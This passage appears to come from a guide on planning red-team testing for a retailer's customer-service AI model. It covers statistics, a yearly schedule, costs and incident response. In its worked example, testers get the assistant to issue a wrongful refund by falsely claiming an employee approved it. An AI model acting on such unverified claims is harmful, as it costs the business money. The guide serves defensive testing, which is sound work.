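If one kind of failure at least doubles, for example from 10 to 20 in 100 conversations, the engineer runs another 300 conversations of that kind on both versions before anyone decides.

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, the retailer would need about 6,000 attempts. Testing therefore can't rule out rare wrongful refunds, and the retailer has to limit the damage with the $50 cap in the payment software. The cap also helps it decide how much human testing is enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security as making an attack cost more than it gains. If two skilled testers need five days to obtain a single $50 refund and can't repeat it, few thieves will try.

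The year might go like this:

| Month | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Launch | Outside exercise and release test, then a second release test after a fix |
| April | Planned date | In-house exercise |
| May | The assistant gains a tool for changing delivery addresses | Release test, and two people attack the new tool for two days |
| July | Planned date | In-house exercise |
| August | The daily check records 14 successes | Release test on the live version, which leads the engineer to a changed provider filter |
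| September | The provider announces that the pinned model will retire | Release test on two possible replacements |
| October | Planned date, and researchers publish a new attack | In-house exercise that includes the attack, then a release test after a fix |
| November and December | Busiest season | No planned changes, but the daily checks continue |

Suppose the outside testers in January persuade the assistant to issue a refund by claiming that an employee has already approved it. The retailer changes the payment tool so that it checks the order system for the approval and ignores the customer's claim. An attacker would change the wording, so the engineer tests the fix on at least 60 new conversations of the same kind instead of just replaying the original. If none succeeds, the attack's true success rate is probably below 5%. The retailer then runs a full release test, in case the fix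 has blocked genuine refunds or weakened something else. Afterwards, the outside testers spend half a day trying to get around the fix, and the engineer adds the attack to the regression test.

If the daily check produces a wrongful refund or a data leak, the engineer should immediately switch off the tool involved and let employees handle those requests. Megas and colleagues similarly recommend responding to an incident by reducing what the model can access, finding the cause in the logs and restoring a stable version.

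If the retailer also changes the assistant's instructions five times, it runs 12 release tests in the year. Together with the daily checks, that makes about 46,000 conversations, which cost about $9,000 at 20 cents each. The exercises take 54 working days, which cost $54,000 at $1,000 a day. Someone also has to read roughly 2,700 flagged conversations, which takes about 220 hours at five minutes each. Cutting the automated tests would save the retailer very little.
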